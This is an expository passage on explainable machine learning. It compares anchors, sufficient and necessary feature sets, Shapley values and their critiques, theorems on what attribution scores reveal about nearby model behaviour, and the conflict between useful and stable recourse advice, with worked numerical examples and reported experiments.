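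In the linear example, if all three features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 3, the rule "x₁ is at least 1" has a precision of 99.9% and a coverage of 50%. Adding "x₂ is at least 1" raises the precision to 100% but halves the coverage. Loosening the original rule to "x₁ is at least 0.5" gives a precision of 97% and a coverage of 62.5%. All three rules meet a precision target of 95%, so the loosened rule is the best of them because it has the highest coverage.

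An anchor's precision is an average, so the exceptions may lie close to x. It also applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran Anchors on MNIST digits and found that the resulting sets of pixels kept the prediction for 98% of digits when an attack made small changes to the other pixels, 91% when those pixels took random values, and only 16% when they turned black.

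### Guarantees when more features are revealed

In the guaranteed version, a sufficient set stays sufficient when more features are fixed. This can fail when the unfixed features are set to baseline values. In the last section's example, f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the output is 0 at both the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so the empty set is sufficient, but fixing x₁ alone changes the output to 1. A user who sees a short list of words may reasonably expect that adding more of the original text won't change the prediction. Researchers also use the name stability for this property, although here it concerns the prediction and not the scores.

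Multiplicative smoothing guarantees this for a modified model. The smoothed model makes many copies of the input, keeps each visible feature in a copy with probability λ, blanks the rest, and averages the class probabilities. Revealing one more feature can affect only the fraction λ of copies that keep it. In each of those copies, a class probability can change by at most 1, so the average changes by at most λ.

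After r more features, the top class may have lost rλ and the runner-up may have gained rλ. If their probabilities were p₁ and p₂, the prediction can't change as long as

r < (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

With a gap of 0.7 and λ = 0.1, the user can safely reveal any three more features. A smaller λ gives a stronger guarantee, but the model receives less of each input and may become less accurate. If the averages come from sampling, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

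A weaker guarantee needs no smoothing. It comes from revealing r random features at a time and counting how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 trials are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many features there are. A high rate doesn't rule out a single feature that would always flip the prediction, because few of the trials may include it.

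### Networks that output their own sets

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid searching altogether by training a network to output a sufficient set with each prediction. The network produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that reach 0.5 form the set. Each training step runs the network twice:

1. Run it on the original input to get a prediction and a set.
2. Keep the features in the set and change the others, using a baseline, random values or an attack, depending on the version of sufficiency.
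3. Run it on the altered input.
4. Adjust the weights to make the first prediction correct, make the second agree with it, and keep the set small.

They tested the attack version on three image datasets. The table compares it with Anchors and two other search methods, SIS and a gradient-based search. It shows the average share of pixels in the set, then how often the set kept the prediction under attack.

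| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.4%, 99% | 13.0%, 90% | 0.46%, 81% |
| Anchors | 9.0%, 98% | 20.9%, 86% | 20.3%, 89% |
| SIS | 2.4%, 98% | 0.9%, 85% | 0.15%, 77% |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 98% | 60.7%, 92% | 79.0%, 91% |

Explaining an ImageNet prediction took about 0.0001 seconds, compared with two to four and a half minutes for the searches. The extra training requirements lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on CIFAR-10, but raised it by 0.15 on MNIST.

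The sets aren't proven to keep the output fixed, because a stronger attack might change the output where the one tested failed. The comparison also involves different models. The searches explained ordinary networks, while the new method explained networks trained on altered inputs, which makes their predictions easier to preserve. The method therefore doesn't help someone who needs to explain an existing model.

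Very small sets may also be less informative than they look. With random values in the other pixels, the MNIST sets averaged 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and kept the prediction 99% of the time. Five pixels can hardly show the shape of a digit. The choice of pixels may instead encode the answer, since the same network selects the pixels and then classifies the resulting image.

On text, the sets were much larger. For IMDB film reviews, they contained 29% of the words when mask tokens replaced the rest, and 50% when random words did. Both kinds of set kept the prediction at least 95% of the time. Anchors' sets contained only about 1% of the words, but they kept the prediction just 40% of the time when mask tokens replaced the rest. A fifth of the Anchors searches also ran past the ten-minute limit. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur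 and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training to models that predict the next step in loan applications and support tickets, and found no loss of accuracy.

### Necessary sets

A small sufficient set can leave out features that matter. If two passages in a prompt state the same fact, either is sufficient for the answer, so a minimal set contains only one. Someone who wants to remove the model's access to that fact needs to know about both.

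One approach is to look for contrastive sets, which are minimal sets of features that can change the prediction when they are free and all other features are fixed. In the linear example at radius 2, the contrastive sets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Every sufficient set must include a feature from each contrastive set, since otherwise a whole contrastive set would be free to change the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) explain in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that the minimal sets that meet this condition are exactly the minimal sufficient sets. In this example they are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, as before.

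*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) measures both properties by degree. Let f_S be the average output when the features in S are fixed and the rest take random values from a reference distribution. Let f_∅ be the average when nothing is fixed, and f_rest the average when only the features outside S are fixed. Then

sufficiency gap = |f(x) − f_S|

necessity gap = |f_rest − f_∅|

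A set is sufficient if it keeps the output close to f(x), and necessary if the output returns to its average without it. The method searches for a set of limited size that minimises

α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

where the user chooses α between 0 and 1. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two passages is present and 0 if both are missing, with missing passages as the reference. One passage has a sufficiency gap of 0 but a necessity gap of 1, because the other still supports the answer. Both together have gaps of 0. If the answer needed both passages, each one alone would instead be necessary but not sufficient.

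A sufficient set and a necessary set usually overlap. Suppose both gaps are at most ε, and adding features to the sufficient set keeps it sufficient. If the two sets shared no features, the features outside the necessary set would include the whole sufficient set. The model's average output with those outside features fixed would then be within ε of both f(x) and f_∅, which is impossible if f(x) and f_∅ are more than 2ε apart.

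The paper tests this on a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans shown, the sufficient sets covered one or two of the bleeds but never all of them, while the necessary sets covered at least part of every bleed. Hiding a necessary set lowered the predicted probability to about 0.64, the network's output for an average image. That is still above one half, so a set can be "necessary" in this sense even if hiding it doesn't reverse the diagnosis.

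For a network that detects smiles, the sufficient set was the mouth, and the necessary set added mainly the dimples and eyes. The researchers filled in the hidden parts with an image generator. When they hid only the mouth, it drew another smile because the rest of the face implied one. The result therefore depends on which features occur together in real faces as well as on what the network uses. Integrated Gradients and three other attribution methods often found sufficient sets in these images, but none found small necessary ones.

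### The dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values mix sufficiency and necessity. The change in output when a feature switches to its actual value measures how sufficient the feature is if it switches first, while all the others are still at reference values, and how necessary it is if it switches last. Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) make this connection in *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*. Because a Shapley value averages these changes over all orders, it can hide both how sufficient and how necessary a feature is.

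Huang and Marques-Silva have argued since *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can be seriously misleading. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their input values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take, however far from the input. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. They showed that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

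*Explainability is Not a Game*, the later journal version of their argument, imagines a college that predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student takes up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For the rest, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban homes, 4 for other arts students and 0 for everyone else. An honours student in the sciences, from an urban home, therefore gets a prediction of 1. Honours status alone is sufficient for it, and is the only relevant feature. With every combination of features equally likely, the SHAP scores are:

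| Feature | SHAP score | In a minimal sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|
| Honours status | 0 | yes |
| Urban home | 0.08 | no |
| Field of study | −0.5 | no |

Honours status scores zero because its effects cancel. If the field is unknown, learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number of activities, since she might otherwise have been an arts student with 7. If the field is known to be science, learning this raises the expected number from 0.5 to 1.

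Marques-Silva and Huang give another example in which the output is already a yes-or-no decision. The output is 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and changing any of the last three features would flip it. Those three form the only minimal sufficient set. Yet x₁ has the largest score, 0.17, while each of the others has −0.12.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9% it had the largest score. Counted by input, these rates fall to about 10% and 0.2%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones when there are more features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends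 the examples to a continuous model where the only feature with any local effect scores zero.

The published defences of SHAP scores are weak. Létoffé and colleagues quote one that relies on SHAP's wide use and role in scientific discoveries, and reply that popularity can't establish rigour. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers requiring the smallest sufficient sets instead of minimal ones, but this wouldn't justify the scores because most of the examples have only one minimal set.

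A better defence is that the scores are meant to divide up a prediction's difference from the average, not to identify sufficient sets. The student's prediction is 0.42 below the average of 1.42, and her field accounts for that difference because arts students raise the average, so the scores are correct as contributions.

But users have reason to expect something else, because a 2010 paper on Shapley explanations, quoted by Marques-Silva and Huang, says that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" will get a score of zero. Shapley values guarantee this only for features that never influence any prediction, a property called Sensitivity(b). A feature with no influence on the prediction being explained can still get a nonzero score. The examples therefore don't refute Shapley values as contributions, but they do show that a high score shouldn't be treated, as it commonly is, as evidence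 that a feature settled the decision. They also count against SHAP as a measure of local importance, since honours status is the only feature that could change the student's prediction on its own.

One partial fix is to explain whether the prediction stays the same, rather than its numerical value. For the student, the output becomes 1 if the model predicts one activity and 0 otherwise. Honours status then scores ½ and the other features score zero. This doesn't help with the four-feature example, where the outputs are already 0 and 1.

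Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé propose a more thorough correction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the function v(S) that SHAP puts into the Shapley formula, not to the formula itself. The new version sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 if it isn't. A feature then gets credit only in the orders where fixing it makes the set sufficient, so its score is above zero if it is relevant and zero otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares this to measures of voting power, which credit a voter whose vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

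In the linear example at radius 2, the rule gives x₁ a score of ⅔ and the other two features ⅙ each. At radius 1, x₁ gets the full score of 1. In the four-feature example, x₁ gets zero and the other three get ⅓ each.

Létoffé and colleagues compared their tool, nuSHAP, with SHAP on eleven datasets. They measured how well the two tools' top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. When SHAP's scores were ranked by absolute value, the average agreement was 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.31 on the Adult income data and zero on MNIST. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the rankings, but that claim is too strong for iris. Disagreement alone also can't show which ranking is more useful. An MNIST explanation took 49 seconds with nuSHAP and 281 with SHAP, but SHAP was faster on several small datasets.

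For complex models, nuSHAP counts a set of features as sufficient if no sampled input with the same values for those features gets a different prediction, so its guarantees apply only to the sampled inputs. When the model has many features, no other sampled input may share those values, in which case the set passes without being compared with anything.

Even exact corrected scores lose information, because a set that keeps the prediction 99.9% of the time counts the same as one that never does. They can also hide differences in local importance. In the linear example at radius 3, the only sufficient set contains all three features, so each feature scores ⅓, even though x₁ has four times the slope of the others.

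## What a score reveals about the model's behaviour nearby

People often read a score as evidence of what would happen if the feature changed. For example, Ruishan Liu and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the eligibility rules of cancer trials. They took a value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as an example of a common mistake. They prove that scores from a family of methods can't support such a conclusion without further knowledge of the model.

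### Testing a claim with a score

They treat the user's task as a statistical test. The user sees the scores at x and must choose between two claims about feature j:

- The output doesn't respond. It stays the same while x_j moves by up to δ and the other features stay fixed.
- The output responds. It changes by at least ε somewhere in that range.

The user can apply any rule, including a randomized one, that turns the scores into an answer. The rule's true positive rate is the probability that it returns "responds" for a model that does respond. Its true negative rate is the probability that it returns "doesn't respond" for a model that doesn't. Both rates are worst cases over all the models the user considers possible.

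Someone who ignores the scores and answers "responds" 30% of the time has a true positive rate of 0.3 and a true negative rate of 0.7. The two rates of any such guesser add up to 1, so the scores help only if some rule pushes the total above 1. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is that no rule can do this if the attribution method is complete and linear:

true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

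"Linear" is a weaker requirement here than in the axioms discussed earlier. It applies only to models that are sums of one-feature functions, and requires each feature to get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP are complete and linear.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take values outside the neighbourhood, and the baseline must assign some probability to those values. If the baseline is the training data, one training example with such a value is enough. Second, the models the user considers possible must include functions that behave in either of the two ways near x and are piecewise linear farther out. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

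The same result holds for any other pair of behaviours near x, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls. So a loan applicant can't rely on these scores to decide whether to raise or lower a figure either.

### How one score fits opposite behaviours

The proof constructs models that behave differently near x but get the same score. In an example with one feature, the input is x = 0, the radius is 1 and the baseline is 3. By completeness, the score is f(0) − f(3). The function can behave in any way between −1 and 1, then continue in a straight line from 1 to 3. The slope of that line determines f(3), and therefore the score.

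| Behaviour between −1 and 1 | Slope from 1 to 3 for a score of 0 | Slope from 1 to 3 for a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 0 | 0 | −5 |
| f(x) = x | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| f(x) = −x | 0.5 | −4.5 |

Scores of 0 and 10 are each compatible with an output that is flat, rising or falling near x. Suppose the user's rule outputs "responds" with probability t when the score is 0. This probability is the same for the flat and rising models, so the rule's true positive rate is at most t and its true negative rate is at most 1 − t. The two rates therefore sum to at most 1.

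The same functions work with more features if the model's output doesn't depend on the added features, which then score zero in every case. If the baseline is a distribution, the average output over it replaces f(3). When only 1% of the baseline is at 3 and the rest is at 0, the flat model can still reach a score of 10, but it needs a slope 100 times as steep.

The no free lunch theorem guarantees only that an explanation fits badly in some neighbourhood, whereas this result applies to the neighbourhood of x itself, for every x.

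Limiting the model's steepness isn't enough on its own, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out. The three models that score 0 in the table, for example, never have a slope steeper than 1. A limit does help if the baseline is close. Suppose no slope can exceed 1 and the baseline is at 1.4 instead of 3. The flat model then scores between −0.4 and 0.4, and the rising one scores between −1.4 and −0.6, so you can tell them apart by their scores.

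### Slopes and small radii

The gradient does better when the task is very local. Bilodeau and colleagues consider how to tell whether the output changes by more than εδ within a radius δ of x, or by no more than half that. They prove that one can use the gradient at x to distinguish the two cases perfectly if δ is small enough. Complete and linear methods fail at this task however small δ is, because their scores still depend on the baseline.

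The required radius depends on the model, but the published result fixes the radius before considering the model. For any radius δ chosen in advance, the function 2εx²/δ changes by 2εδ within that radius, yet its slope at x = 0 is zero, the same as a constant function's. No rule based on the slope at that point can therefore distinguish the two.

Once we know a limit M on the model's curvature, the slope predicts the change in output over a distance δ with an error of at most Mδ²/2. The rule "the output responds if the slope is steeper than ¾ε" is then always right for any radius up to ε/(2M). With M = 2 and ε = 0.4, the rule works up to a radius of 0.1.

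### The sign of a contribution

The theorem is about the worst model in a large class, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often a contribution misleads in a very small class. Their models have the form

f(x) = axⁿ − x

where n is at least 2 and a is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The input is x = 1. They compare the sign of the score with the sign of the slope, which tells the user whether a small increase in x would raise the output. The two signs disagree for between 25% and 50% of the models, provided that the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1.

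Take n = 2 and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope at 1 is 2a − 1, and the score is

f(1) − average f = (a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1

If a = 1, the slope is 1 but the score is −0.64. A user who decreased x because of the negative score, hoping to raise the output, would lower it instead. The slope and the score have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

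The proof also assumes that the baseline averages zero, which the stated result leaves out. Without this condition, the error rate can be much lower. For example, if the baseline is always 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models. The high error rate comes from averaging over inputs on the far side of zero, where this model behaves quite differently.

### Tests on trained networks

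To find out whether ordinary training avoids these problems, Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME on eight datasets. Five were tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age. The other three were the image sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained ten networks on each dataset from different random starting points and explained predictions for 20 test inputs per dataset.

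For each feature, they moved its value to 20 evenly spaced points within 10% of its full range on either side and recorded the outputs. These gave the correct answers to two questions:

- In the recourse task, does the output tend to be higher when the feature goes up than when it goes down? The rule answers yes if the score exceeds a threshold.
- In the spurious-feature task, does the output vary by more than it does in 80% of comparable cases? The rule answers yes if the size of the score exceeds a threshold.

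They plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate at 40 thresholds. Unlike the theorem, these rates are averages over features and inputs.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average of the data as its baseline than with each feature's lowest value. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better than guessing, but in many cases they weren't. On the image data, every method was close to guessing. Using ranges from 1% to 50% instead of 10% gave similar results.

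Contributions would do badly at the recourse task even if the networks were linear, which makes the result less surprising. With the average as the baseline, a linear model's contribution is w_j(x_j − average). Its sign is the opposite of the slope's for people below the average, so it's wrong about half the time. With the lowest value as the baseline, the difference is never negative and the sign is always right, which may be why that baseline did better. A user who wants a direction from Integrated Gradients can divide each score by the feature's difference from the baseline, which gives the average slope along the line from the baseline to the input. The experiments didn't test this.

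The image tests also put some of the local methods at a disadvantage. The correct answers concerned one pixel changing by up to a tenth of its range, but SmoothGrad and LIME added noise about three times as large to every pixel at once. LIME also had to estimate at least 784 coefficients from only 100 noisy copies. Neither problem affects the plain gradient, but it did no better. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so their slopes better predicted the effects of larger changes.

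### Querying the model directly

In these tests, getting the correct answers took fewer runs of the network than computing the SHAP scores. Finding the direction of one feature's effect took 20 runs, or about 200 for ten features. A SHAP explanation for tabular data used 500 feature subsets and 100 reference inputs, or 50,000 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model to answer it.

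They analyse a simple version for the spurious-feature question. Suppose the output is 0 at x, and the user wants to know whether it reaches ε anywhere as feature j increases by up to δ. Suppose also that the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature. The user tries n random values in the range and answers "responds" if any output is above zero. This rule never raises a false alarm, and its true positive rate is

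1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula follows from the limit L. If the output reaches ε at some point, it must stay above zero for a distance of ε/L on each side. That stretch is 2ε/L long, so each random query lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ).

With L = 1, a change of 0.05 in the feature and a response of 0.01, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries give a true positive rate above 90%. Testing ten features jointly is much harder, because a query must land in the right stretch for all ten at once. The probability of that is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, so reaching a 90% true positive rate takes about 22,000 queries. Bilodeau and colleagues give a figure of roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels. They also prove that the number of queries any strategy needs grows exponentially with the number of features, unless the user knows more about the model.

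The formula is too optimistic when the response is at the edge of the range, where only half of the stretch lies inside. If all ten features have to be near their upper limits, the chance per query is 0.2¹⁰, and a 90% detection rate takes about 22 million queries. An evenly spaced grid avoids this problem. With three values per feature, every point in a feature's range is within 0.0084 of a tested value, which is less than ε/L = 0.01. Testing all combinations for ten features takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries and always finds the response. Testing the features one at a time takes only 30 queries but can miss a response that needs several features to change together.

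The guarantee also depends on knowing L. For a trained network, the user may have only a rough upper limit, and with ten features, doubling L multiplies the number of random queries needed by about a thousand. Without any limit, queries can prove that the output responds but can't rule out a response they missed.

### Whether an explanation rules anything out

Bilodeau and colleagues fix a question and ask whether the scores can answer it. Günther and colleagues ask the more general question of whether an explanation rules out any predictions at all. Their definition of an informative explanation, which came up earlier for gradients, works like this:

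1. List all the models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep those that give the observed prediction at x. Call them group A.
3. From group A, keep those that would also get the observed explanation. Call them group B.
4. Draw a random sample of n inputs and list the sets of predictions that each group could make on it.

The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which group A allows a set of predictions that group B doesn't. It is uninformative if group B still allows everything on every sample. The table gives the main results.

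| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a known limit on steepness; all polynomials | functions with limits on both steepness and how fast the slopes change; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees up to a known depth |
| Anchors with a precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees up to a known depth |
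| Anchors with a precision of 100% | | trees of any depth |

The negative results for gradients rest on the tiny wiggles described earlier. For example, the function

2x − 0.001 sin(9000x)

never differs from 2x by more than 0.001, but its slope at zero is −7 instead of 2.

SHAP uses outputs from much farther away, but this doesn't let it rule out more. Apart from the average output, its scores depend only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x. When features are continuous, a random sample will almost never contain such an input. A deep enough tree can therefore make any predictions on the sample and still have leaves thin enough to produce the observed scores.

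A SHAP score may not reveal how the model behaves nearby, even when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. This is SHAP's best case, because each feature's score is exactly its own function's value minus that function's average. A borrower aged 40 learns what the model adds for an age of 40, relative to the average, but the function may jump to a different value at 40.1. Limiting the depth of a tree model helps because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it can't take arbitrary values at many points while also matching the scores.

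SHAP can also be uninformative for simple models when the features are correlated. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and the model is constant on each square of a known grid, with an average output of zero. SHAP scores depend partly on the model's outputs for unequal pairs. Because these pairs never occur in the data, their outputs can take whatever values produce the observed scores without affecting real predictions.

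If an anchor has a precision of 100%, no input that matches its rule can get a different prediction from x. At 99.9%, the explanation is uninformative for trees of any depth, because every matching input in a finite sample could be one of the exceptions.

That result shows how strict the definition is. If 0.1% of matching inputs are exceptions, the chance that ten matching inputs picked at random are all exceptions is 10⁻³⁰. A user would be right to expect the same prediction for nearly all matching inputs, but the definition counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. By the same standard, high accuracy on test data would reveal nothing about new inputs unless the user knew the model was simple. Günther and colleagues leave for future work an extension to conclusions that hold with high probability.

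Any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations is still uninformative for the unrestricted model classes, because a flexible enough model can satisfy each one in a tiny part of the input space. The same is true of imperfect anchors that don't overlap.

### How far the two frameworks apply

An informative explanation can still fail to answer the user's question. Suppose a model has one feature, spread evenly between −4 and 4, and the user knows that the model is a decision tree with a depth of at most 2. SHAP is informative for this class. One such tree always outputs 0. Another outputs 0 below 0.5, 1 from 0.5 to 2, and −0.75 above 2. Both trees output 0 at x = 0 and have an average output of 0, so SHAP gives the feature a score of 0 in both cases. But only the second tree's output can change when the feature moves from 0 by up to 1.

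The frameworks also appear to contradict each other about gradients, which pass the test of Bilodeau and colleagues but are uninformative for differentiable functions according to Günther and colleagues. The difference is whether the radius is chosen before or after the model is known. For any given model with a gradient, the slope describes its behaviour well at some radius, but no radius is sure to work if the user doesn't know the model.

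Neither set of theorems shows that scores usually mislead for trained networks. The counterexamples are simple functions, but training may rarely produce a network that is flat near x and changes at just the right rate farther away. The experiments are better evidence on this point, and they give good reason to distrust contributions for local questions, even allowing for the problem with signs. They also give some reason to use slopes on tabular data.

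For some users, the worst case is still the right standard. An auditor may face a developer who wants to hide something, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested a model built to deceive in this way. Günther and colleagues are less concerned about debugging and exploration, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm, than about high-risk decisions, where people expect to rely on what they read.

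### What extra knowledge restores

Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if the provider adds a radius r and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it, even if the gradient can change at any speed elsewhere. For example, if the slope is 2 and the limit is 1, the user can apply the curvature formula above to predict that moving the feature by 0.5 will change the output by 1, give or take 0.125.

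SHAP scores also need extra information to be informative about the model's behaviour near x. In their paper on explanation cards, which are short guides to what an explanation does and doesn't imply, Günther and colleagues propose reporting a region around x and how far each score can vary within it. They prove that SHAP scores become informative when the region has positive probability and the variation is small enough. Because of completeness, if three scores can vary by at most 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the output can vary by at most 0.04.

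Stable scores still don't show which way the output would move when a feature changes. In one example, a model predicts heart disease, and the SHAP scores for age rise steadily with age among patients similar to the one being explained. A doctor might conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if she were older. But when the researchers raised her age and kept everything else fixed, the predicted risk fell. The scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a plot of the age scores leaves those changes out.

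The plot shows the true effect only if the model is a sum of one-feature functions. It is approximately right if the model is close to such a sum within the region. To measure how close the model is, Günther and colleagues calculate how much each score varies among inputs with the same value of its own feature. If the average variance is at most ε for each of d features, some sum of one-feature functions matches the model in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. The bound is loose when there are many features. For 20 features, an ε of 0.0001 guarantees only that the mean squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2.

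Their card therefore adds a direct check. It varies the age of each of the 50 patients nearest to the one in question and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two lines around the plot. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't read the plot as the effect of age. The check makes the card much safer to use, but the information about how changing age would affect the prediction comes from querying the model, not from SHAP.

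### Advice that is both useful and stable

A person who wants a different decision needs to know which way to change their features. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat the scores as that direction, with a positive score meaning "increase this feature" and a negative one meaning "decrease it". They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever a good enough result exists within a distance δ of the input x, following the direction leads to one within that distance. They also want the method to be stable, meaning that the scores change continuously with x, so that similar people get similar advice.

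They prove that these goals conflict. For any δ, and any goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no method achieves both. The only exceptions are goals that nobody can reach or that everyone has already reached. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't require completeness, so it also applies to SmoothGrad and to methods not yet invented.

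The model f(x) = x² is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by up to 2.

1. Moving right works if (x + 2)² ≥ x² + 1, which means that x is at least −0.75.
2. Moving left works if x is at most 0.75.
3. The score must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75.
4. A continuous score has to pass through zero somewhere in between. But a score of zero gives no direction, and both directions work there.

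SmoothGrad is always stable, so it must fail somewhere. Here it fails only at x = 0, where its score of 2x is zero and gives no direction. A method that always finds the nearest good result would never fail like this, but its advice would jump from "left" to "right" at zero. Two nearly identical people could then get opposite advice, which may look arbitrary even though both pieces of advice would work.

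Integrated Gradients fails much more widely in another of their examples. The model is f(x) = exp(−x²), which peaks at zero, and the user wants to lower the output. With a baseline of 0, the score is f(x) − 1, which is negative on both sides of the peak. Users who follow the sign would therefore all move left, even those far to the right, where moving left raises the output. Reading the sign the other way would mislead users on the left instead.

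Fokkema and colleagues also tested a model that accepts profile pictures if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, either darkening or lightening the background would have helped. The gradient methods scored every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Changing every pixel equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of these scores helped the user.

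The conflict disappears for some models. If the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the accepted region, each refused person has a single nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly as the person's details change. Advice to move towards that point is then both useful and stable.

The loan model meets this condition, because the bank approves anyone whose income is at least $50,000 and whose 2 × savings − 0.5 × debt is at least $10,000. If every dollar of change counts equally, the refused applicant's nearest approved point has $10,000 more income, about $6,600 more savings and about $1,600 less debt. Her slopes of 0 for income, 2 for savings and −0.5 for debt point in a different direction. Following them would mean saving more and paying off debt, but her score can't go above 40 without a higher income.

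Most models are not this simple, and adding one squared feature to a linear model can bring the conflict back. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people all the directions that work instead of one, so the explanation would no longer be a single list of scores. In the x² example, someone between −0.75 and 0.75 would then learn that moving in either direction is good enough, and nobody would get a score of zero where a change could help.

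## How the definitions compare, and how their choices are tested

The definitions can disagree even about a model with two features that don't interact. Take

f(x) = 5x₁ + min(x₂, 4)

with a positive decision whenever the output is above 3. At the input (0.2, 10), the output is 1 + 4 = 5, so the decision is positive. The baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

| Definition | Question | x₁ | x₂ |
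|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | How fast does the output change as this feature starts to move? | 5 | 0 |
| Local importance, radius 0.5 | How much can this feature change the output on its own? | 2.5 | 0 |
| Local importance, radius 10 | The same, over a wider range | 50 | 4 |
| Contribution | How much of the rise from 0 to 5 comes from this feature? | 1 | 4 |
| Sufficient set, radius 0.5 | Does fixing this feature alone keep the decision positive? | yes | no |
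| Sufficient set, radius 10 | The same, over a wider range | no | no |
| Sufficient set, baseline version | Is the decision still positive when the other feature is 0? | no | yes |

The slope of x₂ is zero because of the cap at 4, and x₂ would have to fall by more than 6 before the output changed. Its contribution is 4 because the output would be 4 points lower if x₂ were 0. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same contributions here because each feature has a separate term.

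At radius 0.5, x₁ can fall to −0.3, which lowers the output to 2.5 and flips the decision. Fixing x₁ prevents this, and x₂ can then move between 9.5 and 10.5 without effect. At radius 10, x₂ can fall to 0, where the output is 1 even with x₁ fixed, so both features have to stay fixed. At any radius below 0.4, neither feature has to stay fixed, because the output can't fall as far as 3.

The most important feature is therefore x₁ by slope and x₂ by contribution. The two versions of sufficiency also give different features.

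### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly described disagreement as methods choosing different top features or giving those features opposite signs. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable.

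The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two lists have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position in both. They then compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP on four datasets.

One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that records seven features for each criminal defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues found the same two clusters.

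For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Some of these measures should be compared with chance. Two random lists of five of the seven COMPAS features share 71% of their features on average, so high feature agreement on COMPAS means little. The news texts had about 44 words each, and two random rankings of 44 words would have an average rank agreement of about 0.02, so a rank agreement of just under 0.1 is only slightly above chance.

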